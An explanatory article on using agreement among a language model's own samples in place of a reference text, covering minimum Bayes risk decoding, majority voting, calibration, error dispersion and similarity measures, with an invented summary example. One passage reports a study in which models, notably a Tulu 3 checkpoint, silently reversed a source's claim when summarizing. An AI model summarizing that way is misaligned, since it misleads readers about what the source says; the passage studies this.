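# Agreement among a language model's own samples as a substitute for a reference text

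## What does it mean to use a model's own samples in place of a reference?

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far, and generates text by picking one word at a time. When it picks randomly, the same prompt yields many different texts. Several methods score each of these texts by how well it agrees with the others, and treat high agreement as a sign of quality. Researchers have used these methods in translation, summarization, question answering and the training of new models.

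Someone who has a model's summary of a long document may want to know whether the summary is right. Researchers usually test this by comparing it with a reference, a text they take to be correct, most often because a person wrote it. A new document has no reference, and someone who already had one would have little need for the model's summary. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* that references are scarce even in research, because they are slow to write.

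Language models make errors often enough that detecting them matters. Vectara had models from late 2025 summarize more than 7,700 articles using only the article text. Its detector flagged unsupported statements in 13.6% of the summaries by Gemini 3 Pro, more than 10% of those by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 3.3% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the lowest rate. Vectara sells software for detecting such statements, and these figures come from its own detector. A small human evaluation in *Faithful by Design* (2026) also found problems with unsupported claims. One annotator rated 51 summaries of clinical trials on six kinds of faithfulness, and unsupported claims had the worst mean score, 1.55 on a scale from 1 to 3.

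### Faithful to the source, or true of the world

A summary can be right in two senses. It is faithful if the source supports everything in it, and factual if everything in it is true. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a detail that is factual but not faithful. A BBC article about the choice of a candidate for mayor of London never mentioned the year of the election, but the journalist's own summary and one model's summary both added "2016", which was correct.

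Such additions were the norm in that collection. Maynez and colleagues gave 500 articles to three annotators, and 76.9% of the journalists' one-sentence summaries contained at least one word that all three marked as unsupported. The sentences had served as introductions, so they often held facts that the rest of the article did not repeat. A reference is therefore an imperfect standard of faithfulness even where one exists.

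Unfaithful text can also contradict its source. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) illustrates both kinds of error with an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying that the regulator rejected the vaccine contradicts the article, while a sentence about Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine adds a claim that cannot be checked against it.

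Researchers disagree about whether a summary is at fault for adding true information that is not in the source. Maynez and colleagues accept such an addition if it improves the summary. *Averaging Bias* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which evaluators pass a sentence only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it. The advantage of the stricter rule is that evaluators need only the source to apply it.

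A summary can also be factual but unfaithful. If it corrects a false source without saying so, it misleads anyone who wanted to know what the source contains. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, built 940 pairs of documents that differed only in whether their central claim agreed or conflicted with what models had learned. Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarized 66.7% of the conflicting documents faithfully, 32.3 percentage points below its rate for the agreeing ones. One checkpoint of the open model Tulu 3 reversed the claim without telling the reader in 46.9% of the documents on safety-related topics.

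Papers use these terms differently. For example, Soetedjo and colleagues use "factuality" to mean a summary's accuracy with respect to its source, which is faithfulness as defined above.

### Drawing samples

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole text $y$ is the product of these steps:

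$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i} p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens already written. To draw a sample, the program picks the first token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, computes the probabilities for the second, and goes on until it draws a special end marker. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, call the result an unbiased sample: each text turns up exactly as often as the model's distribution implies. The main alternative, greedy decoding, takes the most probable token at every step and so returns the same text every time.

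Temperature, $T$, controls how strongly sampling favors the more probable tokens. The model computes a raw score $s_i$ for each token, and the program samples each token with probability proportional to $\exp(s_i/T)$. At $T = 1$, the model's distribution is unchanged. Lower values sharpen it, so a token twice as probable as another at $T = 1$ is four times as probable at $T = 0.5$. As $T$ approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, so the samples become identical and their agreement carries no information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the typical range for majority voting.

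How much samples vary depends on the task, and in free text they can vary a great deal. Eikema and Aziz drew 1,000 unbiased samples from their translation models for each test sentence. The distinct translations among them covered on average only 16.4% to 57.8% of the total probability, depending on the language pair, and the rest belonged to translations that were never drawn.

### The rule

Kumar and Byrne, in *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation*, start by defining the best translation of a sentence as the one with the lowest expected error, or equivalently the highest expected agreement, when compared with every possible human translation weighted by its probability. Nobody can compute this ideal, because those probabilities are unknown. Statisticians call expected error "risk", so the method is called minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding.

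Making this computable takes two substitutions. The model's distribution stands in for the human one, which is unknown. And since no computer can sum over every possible text, a limited number of texts stands in for the whole distribution. In the form that Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, and others use, those texts are random samples, and the rule is:

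$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} u(y, r_j)$$

Here $y$ ranges over the candidates, the samples that may become the final output. The $r_j$ are $n$ pseudo-references, samples used as references although nobody has checked them. The comparison function $u$, usually called the utility function, scores how well two texts agree. A candidate's consensus score is the average of $u$ over the pseudo-references, and the rule picks the candidate with the highest score.

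Increasing the number of samples $n$ brings the average closer to the model's true expected agreement, but it doesn't make the model's distribution more like the human one. The case for trusting agreement depends on how similar those two distributions are.

The same samples often serve as both candidates and pseudo-references. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, explain that using separate sets can help because pseudo-references should represent the whole range of what the model produces, while candidates only need to be good. Soetedjo and colleagues chose 16 candidates and 64 pseudo-references per article, which requires 1,024 comparisons for one summary. Müller and Sennrich mostly used a single pool of 100 samples, which requires 10,000 comparisons for one sentence. With this many comparisons, whether the method is practical also depends on the choice of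 $u$.

### Majority vote as a special case

Questions with a short exact answer allow a simpler procedure called self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They prompted a model to write out its reasoning and then an answer, sampled many responses, discarded the reasoning, and kept the most frequent answer.

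Majority voting is the MBR rule with a very coarse comparison function. Let $u(y, r) = 1$ if the two texts end in the same answer and 0 otherwise. Summing over the $n$ samples then counts those that share $y$'s answer, and dividing by $n$ gives their fraction. The most frequent answer therefore gets the highest consensus score, as Bertsch and colleagues observed. In the sample problem that Wang and colleagues use, about the income from selling eggs, two of three samples end in $18 and one in a different amount. The first two score 2/3 each and the third scores 1/3.

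Each sample counts once, even though the model assigns some a higher probability than others. This loses nothing, because more probable answers already appear more often among the samples. When Wang and colleagues weighted the votes by the model's length-adjusted probabilities, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems was 74.1%, compared with 74.4% for plain counting.

Free text needs a comparison function that gives partial credit, because exact matching works poorly on entire texts. With unlimited samples, exact matching would select the single most probable text, and Kumar and Byrne object that this penalizes a nearly perfect translation as much as a useless one. With a realistic number of samples, it often can't select any text, because no two samples are identical and each candidate matches only itself.

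### Four summaries of one short article

An invented source reads, "Aldmoor town council voted on 12 March to close the public library. The building will shut on 30 June, and its books will move to the secondary school." Suppose a model, sampled four times, returns these summaries.

| Summary | Text | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| A | Aldmoor council has voted to close the library, which will shut on 30 June; its books will go to the secondary school. | vote; shuts 30 June; books to school |
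| B | Aldmoor's library will shut on 30 June, and the secondary school will take its books. | shuts 30 June; books to school |
| C | After a council vote, Aldmoor's public library will shut on 30 June. | vote; shuts 30 June |
| D | After a council vote, Aldmoor's library will shut on 12 March, and its books will go to the secondary school. | vote; shuts 12 March; books to school |

Summary D has the wrong date, an easy mistake because 12 March appears in the source as the date of the vote. The last column breaks each text into claims, short statements that a reader can check one at a time.

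The comparison function is the number of claims two summaries share, divided by the number of different claims in the two combined. A and B share two claims out of three, which gives 0.67. A and D also share two, but their conflicting dates count as separate claims, so the total is four and the score is 0.50. All four summaries serve as both candidates and pseudo-references.

| Candidate | against A | against B | against C | against D | Consensus score |
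|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The rule picks A, which is faithful and complete. D comes last only because of the date. If D gave the date as 30 June, it would contain the same claims as A, and the two would tie for first at 0.83. Leaving out each summary's comparison with itself would lower all four sums by the same amount, so the order would stay the same.

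The calculation did not use the source. D lost because the other three samples disagreed with it, and if most of the samples had confused the two dates, the same arithmetic would have favored a summary with that error. B and C contain no mistakes, yet they beat D by only 0.06, because this comparison function penalizes missing claims as well as wrong ones. A different function could change the ranking. Exact matching of whole texts would give every summary 0.25 and would not select one, while a majority vote on the closing date alone would reject D, three to one, without deciding among the others.

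### What people do with the agreement

The oldest use is to choose one output, as in the table. Comparing the same four summaries can also flag doubtful claims. The vote, the closing on 30 June and the move of the books each appear in three of the four summaries, while the closing on 12 March appears in one. A reader who has only summary D could use these counts to decide which of its three claims to check first.

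A third use is to merge the samples into a new text. Suppose A had not been sampled. Each of the three correct claims would still appear in two of the samples B, C and D, and the wrong date in only one. A text built from the majority claims would therefore be complete and correct, although none of those samples is both.

The fourth use is training. A program can give a reward of 1 to each sample with the most common closing date, here A, B and C, and 0 to D, then adjust the model to make texts like the rewarded ones more probable. Unlike the other uses, this changes what the model produces for later documents, and it can make an error more probable if most of the samples shared it.

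### From speech recognition to language models

The rule is older than today's language models. Speech recognizers used to output the transcript most likely to be entirely correct, although their users counted wrong words. Stolcke, Konig and Weintraub (1997), in *Explicit Word Error Minimization in N-best List Rescoring*, showed that these two aims can favor different transcripts, and developed an algorithm to minimize the expected number of word errors. Goel and Byrne (1999), in *Task dependent loss functions in speech recognition*, treated word errors as one of several measures of performance. The name "minimum Bayes risk" appears in the title of Goel and Byrne (2000), *Minimum Bayes-risk automatic speech recognition*, and "consensus" in that of Mangu, Brill and Stolcke (2000), *Finding Consensus in Speech Recognition*.

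Kumar and Byrne extended the method to translation in 2004. Their system produced the 1,000 highest-scoring English versions of each Chinese sentence, and the method chose the one closest on average to all the likely ones, which they called a "consensus translation". Because these lists held only the system's top results, they were not representative of its distribution. Eikema and Aziz replaced them with unbiased samples in 2020, after finding that the most probable translation under a neural model is often rare and untypical.

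Self-consistency followed in 2022, for reasoning problems. With 40 samples per question, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on the school mathematics set from 56.5% to 74.4%. That result was for exact answers, but Wang and colleagues thought the approach could extend to free text given a good measure of consistency between two texts, such as whether they agree or contradict each other. Translation researchers were already using several such measures, and a year later Bertsch and colleagues connected that work to self-consistency.

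## Why would agreement among samples indicate that a text is right?

The consensus score uses neither the source document nor any facts about the world, but researchers give two arguments for why it should still indicate whether a text is right. The first is that a language model has learned to write roughly as people do, so agreeing with its samples is similar to agreeing with good human writers. The second is that there are far fewer ways to be right than to be wrong, so samples that agree probably agree on the right content. Experiments support both arguments, but only under certain conditions.

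### The model as a stand-in for human writers

Suppose a hundred careful people summarized the article about Aldmoor's library. Their wording would differ, but nearly everyone who gave a closing date would write 30 June. The summary that agreed best with all the others would have the right date and include whatever most people found worth mentioning. MBR decoding is meant to find this summary. We can expect a model's samples to replace the hundred people's summaries because ordinary training on human text adjusts the model to make the texts in its training data as probable as possible. A model that did this perfectly would produce each text as often as people do.

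Eikema and Aziz tested how close translation models come to that ideal. They trained models to translate between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali, and held back 6,000 sentence pairs per language pair. They compared the human translations of these sentences with random samples from the models and with the results of beam search, the usual way to look for a highly probable translation. Beam search extends several partial translations side by side and keeps the most probable ones at each step. The samples were about as long as the human translations, while beam search mostly produced translations that were too short. The samples also matched human usage of words and word pairs more closely than the beam search results did, for nearly every statistic and language pair.

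So the distribution as a whole resembled human text more than its most probable outputs did, which is a reason to use many samples instead of searching for the most probable text. This is weaker evidence that the content is right, because lengths and word counts are averages over thousands of sentences. A model that confused buyer and seller in every report of a sale would still use both words as often as people do.

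The probability is also spread over many translations. On separate test sets, 1,000 samples covered 6.9% to 9.1% of the probability for English and German and less than 1% for the other languages, compared with 16.4% to 57.8% on the held-back sentences. For 41.5% to 87.3% of those test sentences, depending on the language pair, all 1,000 samples were different, so no translation was more frequent than the others.

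Even when no two samples are identical, some can agree with the rest more than others do. Earlier research had found that the most probable translation under a neural model is often an empty text. Eikema and Aziz drew an empty translation at least once for 7.2% to 29.1% of the held-back sentences, and for those sentences about 1 in 1,000 samples was empty. If the other 999 are all different, each text appears only once, so counting can't separate the empty one from the rest. But it shares no words with them, so under most comparison functions it gets a very low consensus score.

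Eikema and Aziz then applied MBR decoding with 30 samples, using METEOR, a score based on matching words, as the comparison function. On the test sets, the chosen translations averaged 28.8 METEOR points against the human references, compared with 22.4 for a single random sample and 28.6 for beam search. MBR decoding scored higher than beam search on average for Sinhala and Nepali, and lower for German. Eikema and Aziz used METEOR both to choose the translations and to grade them, which biases these results somewhat toward MBR decoding. Using the references to pick the best of the 30 samples would have scored 32.0, so the samples often included a better translation than the one MBR decoding chose.

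For question answering, a more direct test of whether a model's distribution can be trusted is to compare the share of samples that give the same answer with how often that answer is right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports such tests on models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families. Even small base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated, meaning that among questions where 70% of the samples agree, the shared answer is right roughly 70% of the time. Base models were poorly calibrated when they reasoned step by step about mathematics, because the most frequent answer was almost always right although far fewer of the samples agreed on it. Instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests, also worsens calibration. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), it raised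 accuracy by 3.7% on average but increased a standard measure of calibration error by 13.1%.

Even perfect calibration holds only across many questions. If 70% of the samples agree on an answer to each of 100 questions, a calibrated model's majority answer is wrong for about 30 of them, and the level of agreement doesn't show which 30.

### What the theorems prove

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, put the argument about human writers into mathematical form. Let $u_h(y)$ be the expected agreement of a text $y$ with the texts that people would write, let $y^*$ be the text for which this is highest, and let $\hat{y}$ be the text that MBR decoding picks using $n$ samples. The regret is the difference $u_h(y^*) - u_h(\hat{y})$, or how much agreement with people the method gives up. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

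$$\text{Regret} \le 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{36\sqrt{d\ln d}}{n} + 2W$$

The first two terms are the error from estimating agreement with a limited number of samples. Both shrink as $n$ grows, but halving the first takes four times as many samples. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn the model's distribution into the human one. Two texts are far apart if the comparison function treats them very differently. $W$ appears twice because using the model in place of people can both overrate the chosen text and underrate the ideal one.

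The Wasserstein term does not contain $n$, so more samples don't reduce it. Ichihara and colleagues also show that if the comparison function only approximates the one that matters, this adds another term that more samples don't reduce.

The theorem needs several assumptions. The comparison function must turn each text into a list of $d$ numbers, called an embedding, and score two texts by multiplying their embeddings entry by entry and summing the products. BERTScore, a common measure of similarity, does this, but COMET and MetricX, two of the best measures for translation, do not. The proof also assumes that the chosen text has at least as high a consensus score as $y^*$. This is certain only if $y^*$ is among the candidates, and it may well not be when 1,000 samples cover less than a tenth of the probability.

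The bound is also too loose to guarantee anything at ordinary sample sizes. Ichihara and colleagues scale the comparison function so that it never exceeds 1, so the regret can't exceed 1 either. With 768 numbers per embedding, a common size, and 100 samples, the middle term alone is about 26. It falls below 1 only after more than 2,500 samples. The simulation in which the bound came close to the actual regret used $d = 4$. The theorem does, however, separate the part of the error that more sampling can reduce from the part it can't.

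### Right answers coincide and errors scatter

The argument from scattered errors doesn't depend on the model resembling people. Aldmoor's library has one correct closing date and hundreds of possible wrong ones. If the wrong samples each give a different date, the correct date can be the most frequent even when most samples are wrong.

In *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into three testable statements about the similarity between samples for the same input.

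- Sim-Correct: a correct sample is more similar to the other correct samples than an incorrect sample is.
- Sim-Separate: correct samples are more similar to each other than incorrect samples are to each other.
- Sim-Any: a correct sample is more similar to the other samples, whatever they are, than an incorrect sample is.

Sim-Separate is the claim that wrong samples resemble each other less than correct samples do. The consensus score relies on Sim-Any, because nobody knows in advance which samples are correct. Sim-Any can fail while the other two hold. Suppose two of ten samples are correct and identical, and the other eight are wrong, have a similarity of 0.6 to each other, and have nothing in common with the correct two. The other two assumptions hold, because the correct samples are more similar to each other (1.0) than the wrong samples are to each other (0.6) or to the correct ones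 (0). But a correct sample's average similarity to the other nine is 0.11, while a wrong sample's is 0.47, so the consensus score would pick a wrong one.

Xiao and colleagues tested how often the statements hold by drawing 30 samples for each input in three datasets of questions, two of news articles to summarize, and three of requests to turn into database queries. They mostly measured similarity as the share of words two samples have in common. On all eight datasets, the average difference had the predicted sign for all three statements and was largest for Sim-Correct.

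The evidence for single inputs is weaker. Xiao and colleagues divided the factual questions in Natural Questions into groups and tested each group for a statistically significant difference. For Sim-Any, at least 60% of the groups showed one only when each group contained about five or more questions. This is partly because 30 samples of one question are often too few for a test. But pooling questions can also make the link between agreement and correctness look stronger than it is, since easy questions have both more correct samples and more agreement.

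Two other choices affect how far these results apply to free text. Xiao and colleagues counted a summary as correct if it had a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.2 against the reference, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. A summary with a wrong date can easily pass. For summaries, the tests therefore show that samples resembling the other samples also tend to resemble the reference, which is not quite the same as being faithful. The second choice was to draw the 30 samples at six temperatures, from 0.25 to 1.5. High temperatures make odd and incorrect texts more likely, and the statements held more strongly with mixed temperatures than with a fixed temperature of 0.25.

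Similarity to the other samples helped identify correct answers. Given a random correct answer and a random incorrect one, a score based on average similarity ranked the correct one higher about 82% of the time on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, and 74% of the time on Spider, a set of database queries. Scoring by the model's average token probability ranked the correct one higher 75% and 62% of the time, respectively.

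### Two questions with the same accuracy

The effect of scattered errors is easiest to see with exact answers. Suppose a model answers each of two questions correctly in 40% of its samples. On the first question, its errors are spread over six wrong answers with a probability of 10% each. On the second, one wrong answer has a probability of 50% and another has 10%. The table gives the probability that a vote picks the right answer, with ties broken at random.

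| Number of votes | Scattered errors | Concentrated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 47% | 39% |
| 5 | 60% | 39% |
| 9 | 74% | 37% |
| 40 | 99% | 25% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 14% |
| 400 | over 99.9% | 2% |

The case of three votes shows where the difference comes from. On both questions, the right answer appears at least twice with probability 0.352, and then it wins. It appears exactly once with probability 0.432, and then it can win only if the other two samples differ, which makes a three-way tie that it has a one-in-three chance of winning. The other two differ five times out of six when errors are scattered, which adds 0.12 to the probability of winning, but only five times out of 18 when errors are concentrated, which adds 0.04.

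As the number of votes grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, so the vote settles on the most probable answer. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) states both limits for questions with three or more options: accuracy tends to one if the right answer is the most probable, and to zero if some wrong answer is more probable. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a bound on the speed. If there are $A$ possible answers and the most probable one leads the runner-up by a margin $\gamma$, then $N$ votes return it with probability at least

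$$1 - (A-1)\,e^{-N\gamma^2/2}$$

The margin is 0.3 on the question with scattered errors and 0.1 on the other. For a 99% chance that the vote returns the model's most common answer, the bound requires 143 votes on the first question and 1,060 on the second, where the most common answer is wrong. The table shows that fewer votes are enough, but the bound illustrates how strongly the required number depends on the margin.

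Agreement is also higher on the question where voting fails. The most frequent answer to that question has a probability of 50%, compared with 40% on the other question, and two random samples match 42% of the time, compared with 22%. Someone who trusted the result with higher agreement would therefore trust the wrong one.

We also can't tell how reliable a vote among samples is from how often single samples are right. In *Which Answers Agree?*, Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) consider 20 stored answers to one question, eight of them correct, from which a program draws nine at random for a vote. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong answers are all the same, and 97.8% of the time if they are all different.

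With only two possible answers, every wrong sample supports the same wrong answer, so the right one needs more than half of the samples to win. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) treats this as the worst case and notes that an answer with only 20% of the samples can win if the other 80% all differ. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measured how much scattered errors help in practice, using 256 samples from a small Llama model for each of 500 competition mathematics problems. More than half of the samples were right on only 20% of the problems, but the most frequent answer was right on 45%. Voting therefore succeeded mostly on problems where only a minority of the samples were right, because the wrong answers were scattered.

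In the same data, at least one sample was right on 88% of the problems, so on nearly half of all problems the model produced the right answer but voting did not select it. The accuracy of voting stopped improving noticeably after about 64 samples.

### How much agreement would be enough?

If errors are known to be scattered, high agreement can prove that the most probable answer is right. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, call errors diffuse at level $L$ if no single wrong answer has more than $1/L$ of the total probability of being wrong. No wrong answer can then have a probability above $1/L$, so any answer with a higher probability must be right.

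On the question with scattered errors, each wrong answer has a sixth of the total probability of error, so $L = 6$ and the threshold is 17%. The right answer, at 40%, is well above it. On the other question, the main wrong answer has 50 of the 60 percentage points of error, so $L = 1.2$ and the threshold is 83%. No answer reaches it, which is the correct result because the leading answer is wrong.

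Calculating $L$ requires knowing the right answer, so the threshold can't be calculated for a new question. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest measuring $L$ on questions with known answers and applying it to similar ones. They asked three models questions about charts, drew each chart in eight styles, and compared the answers across styles instead of across random samples. When the most frequent answer was wrong, the median $L$ was between 1.33 and 1.50, which corresponds to thresholds of 67% to 75%. Because these are medians, about half of such cases would need a higher threshold.

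With few samples, the observed agreement is also too high on average. Chance partly determines which answer is most frequent in a small set, so that answer's share tends to exceed its true probability. On the question with scattered errors, the top answer among three samples has an average share of 53%, although no answer has a probability above 40%. Khanbayov and Kurban recommend measuring the share of pairs of samples that agree, which does not have this bias.

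### Independent samples and correlated votes

A model's samples for a single prompt are independent, because the program draws each one separately from the same distribution, like repeated rolls of one loaded die. Voting still fails on the question with concentrated errors because the most probable answer is wrong. Disappointing votes are commonly blamed on correlated errors among the samples, but that explanation is misleading for a single prompt.

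The correlation appears across questions. Suppose a model is right in 80% of its samples on half of the questions and in 20% on the other half, or 50% overall. If one sample on a randomly chosen question is right, the question is probably one of the easier ones, so a second sample is right with probability 68% rather than 50%. The correlation between the correctness of the two samples is 0.36, although it is zero within each question.

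Bay and Yearick compared a model's success rate on the same problem across five sessions and found a correlation within problems of about 0.0007. The correlation across a benchmark's problems was between 0.4 and 0.6 for two Llama models on two sets of mathematics problems.

A standard formula from survey statistics converts such a correlation into an effective number of votes. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if sample $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, let $s$ be the average accuracy, and let $r$ be the correlation between two samples of the same question. Each $Y_i$ has variance $s(1-s)$, and each of the $N(N-1)$ ordered pairs has covariance $r\,s(1-s)$. The variance of the fraction of right samples is therefore

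$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_i\right) = \frac{s(1-s)}{N}\,\bigl[1 + (N-1)\,r\bigr]$$

If all the samples were uncorrelated, $N_{\text{eff}}$ of them would give a variance of $s(1-s)/N_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\,r}$$

Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, gives the example of $r = 0.3$ and $N = 8$, where $N_{\text{eff}}$ is $8/3.1$, or about 2.6 effective votes. More samples barely help, because $N_{\text{eff}}$ never exceeds $1/r$, which is 3.3 here.

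The formula for "effective votes" describes how precisely a set of samples measures a model's average accuracy over many questions. For that purpose, ten thousand samples of one problem are worth about two independent ones, as Bay and Yearick calculate, and adding problems is better than adding samples. When the aim is to answer one question, the result of the vote depends on which answer is most probable and by what margin. The name "effective votes" can wrongly suggest that only 2.6 of eight votes count in that case.

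A shared factor, such as the difficulty of the question, can affect all the votes in a majority vote. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves that when this happens, the error rate approaches the share of cases in which a single vote is more likely to be wrong than right as the number of votes grows. In the example with 80% and 20%, that share is one half if each question has only two possible answers. With unlimited votes, the majority would be right on every easier question and wrong on every harder one, so overall accuracy would stay at 50%.

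Nitarach tried to reduce the correlation among samples by giving them different prompts, such as one that suggested working backwards. On 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems, with eight samples each, the model solved an average of 39.3 over 21 runs with identical prompts, and 40, 40 and 38 with three mixtures of prompts. This result would be expected if samples from one prompt are already independent. In that case, different prompts can help only by making the right answer more probable relative to the most probable wrong answer, and these apparently didn't.

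Nitarach also reports negative correlations within individual problems as evidence that the errors scatter, but these are an artifact of the formula. For a single problem with $N$ votes, it always gives $-1/(N-1)$, however many of the votes are right. This is −0.143 for eight votes and −0.067 for sixteen, both of which Nitarach reports.

### What has to be true

Taken together, these results mean that agreement is a sign of a right text only as far as five assumptions hold.

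1. Most of the probability lies on right content. For a vote, it is enough that the right answer is more probable than any single wrong one. A longer text has to meet this condition for each of its claims separately, and a model may do so for the library's closing date but not for what happens to the books.

2. Errors are dispersed. This matters most where fewer than half of the samples are right. A source that invites one particular misreading, as an article with two dates does, concentrates the errors however many samples one draws.

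3. The comparison function registers the differences that matter. A wrong date changes one or two words in a summary, so a function that counts shared words may treat the summary as nearly identical to a correct one.

4. The task has shared content. Good translations of a sentence have to convey the same meaning, but two good poems about the sea need not have anything in common, and agreement would favor the more conventional one. Summaries fall in between, since two faithful summaries can select different facts.

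5. The samples were not trained to agree. Such training can raise agreement without making the shared answer right more often, and when Khanbayov and Kurban trained a model on its own most frequent answers, its accuracy fell in all five runs.

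## How is agreement between two texts measured, and which errors does the measure miss?

Functions for comparing two texts range from matching strings to asking a language model. They differ in which errors they detect, and their running times vary widely. A pool of $n$ samples has $n^2$ pairs to compare, so a function that takes a tenth of a second per pair needs about 17 minutes for 100 samples.

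### Exact match

Exact matching, the comparison used in majority voting, takes the least computation, because a program can count identical answers in one pass without comparing every pair. Oh and Lee (2026) found in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* that choosing among 10 samples by counting identical answers added at most 0.002% to the time needed to generate them.

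Exact matching counts any difference between two texts as complete disagreement, so "15" does not match "fifteen", and "3 pm" does not match "15:00". For short answers, a program can convert such variants to a standard form before counting. Whole summaries can state the same facts in too many ways for conversion rules to cover.

### Word overlap

ROUGE-1 counts the words that two texts share. If a candidate of $a$ words and a reference of $b$ words have $m$ words in common, the precision is $m/a$, the recall is $m/b$, and the usual combination of the two is

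$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{a+b}$$

ROUGE-2 does the same with pairs of adjacent words, and chrF with short sequences of characters, so that "vote" and "voted" partly match. BLEU, the traditional measure for translations, combines the precision of sequences of one to four words with a penalty for short candidates. None of these functions needs a neural network, and in Oh and Lee's tests, a word-overlap score added at most 0.03% to generation time.

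Some scoring functions give the same score whichever of the two texts counts as the reference, which halves the number of comparisons. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) point out in *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* that chrF does this but BLEU does not.

Word overlap takes no account of how much a word matters. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, note that BLEU penalizes an antonym as much as a synonym. The four summaries of the article about Aldmoor's library show how this can affect a consensus score. A is faithful and complete, B and C each omit one claim, and D has the wrong closing date. The table gives their ROUGE-1 $F_1$ scores alongside the earlier scores based on shared claims.

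| Candidate | against A | against B | against C | against D | Consensus score, words | Consensus score, claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.710 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.727 | 0.56 |
| C | 0.47 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.638 | 0.56 |
| D | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.729 | 0.50 |

Ranking the samples by shared claims puts A first and D last. Ranking them by shared words puts D first, even though D has the wrong date and the other three have the right one. D begins like C and ends like A, so it shares many words with both. The wrong date makes up only two of D's 20 words and lowers its score by 0.08. C contains no error but scores 0.09 below D because it is short. D scores only 0.002 above B, so slightly different wording could have reversed their order.

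### Embedding similarity

Embeddings make it possible to match different words with similar meanings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for each token, taking the surrounding text into account. Tokens with similar uses get similar embeddings, so "shut" and "close" nearly match. BERTScore pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text and averages these similarities in both directions. The network has to run only once per sample, and comparing the stored embeddings is fast.

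The same property can hide errors. Because different dates occur in similar sentences, "June" and "March" may also get similar lists, and a function based on those lists may treat a change of month as a small difference.

Some newer methods compute a single embedding for each whole text. In *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026) sorted the samples' embeddings into clusters and chose the sample closest to the center of the largest one. They tested this on summaries of news articles, with up to 256 samples per article. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, ROUGE-1 against the human summaries rose from 29.2 for a random sample to 30.0. For a Qwen model of the same size it rose from 27.8 to 28.2, and for a larger Qwen model it did not rise. ROUGE-1 measures shared wording, so even the gains are weak evidence that the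 chosen summaries were more faithful to the articles.

Competition mathematics gives a clearer measurement because the answers are either right or wrong. A random sample from the small Llama model was right 52.8% of the time. Choosing by the embeddings of entire responses raised this to 63.9% with 256 samples, while choosing by the embeddings of the final answers alone raised it to 69.2% and a majority vote raised it to 71.9%. Ontalvilla and colleagues suggest that a response's embedding also reflects its wording and the structure of its reasoning, even when the final answers are the same. A summary's embedding would likewise mix a wrong date with everything else in the text.

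Clustering is meant for samples that fall into conflicting groups, where a text near the overall average may represent none of them. *ModeX* (2026) describes a similar method based on word overlap. The method treats the samples as a network with stronger links between more similar texts, cuts the network where the links are weakest, and picks the most central text of the dominant group. The benefit of clustering seems to depend on the model. In the mathematics tests by Ontalvilla and colleagues, choosing the sample nearest the overall center was as accurate as clustering for the small Llama model. For the small Qwen model, it was right 85.3% of the time, compared with 89.9% with clustering.

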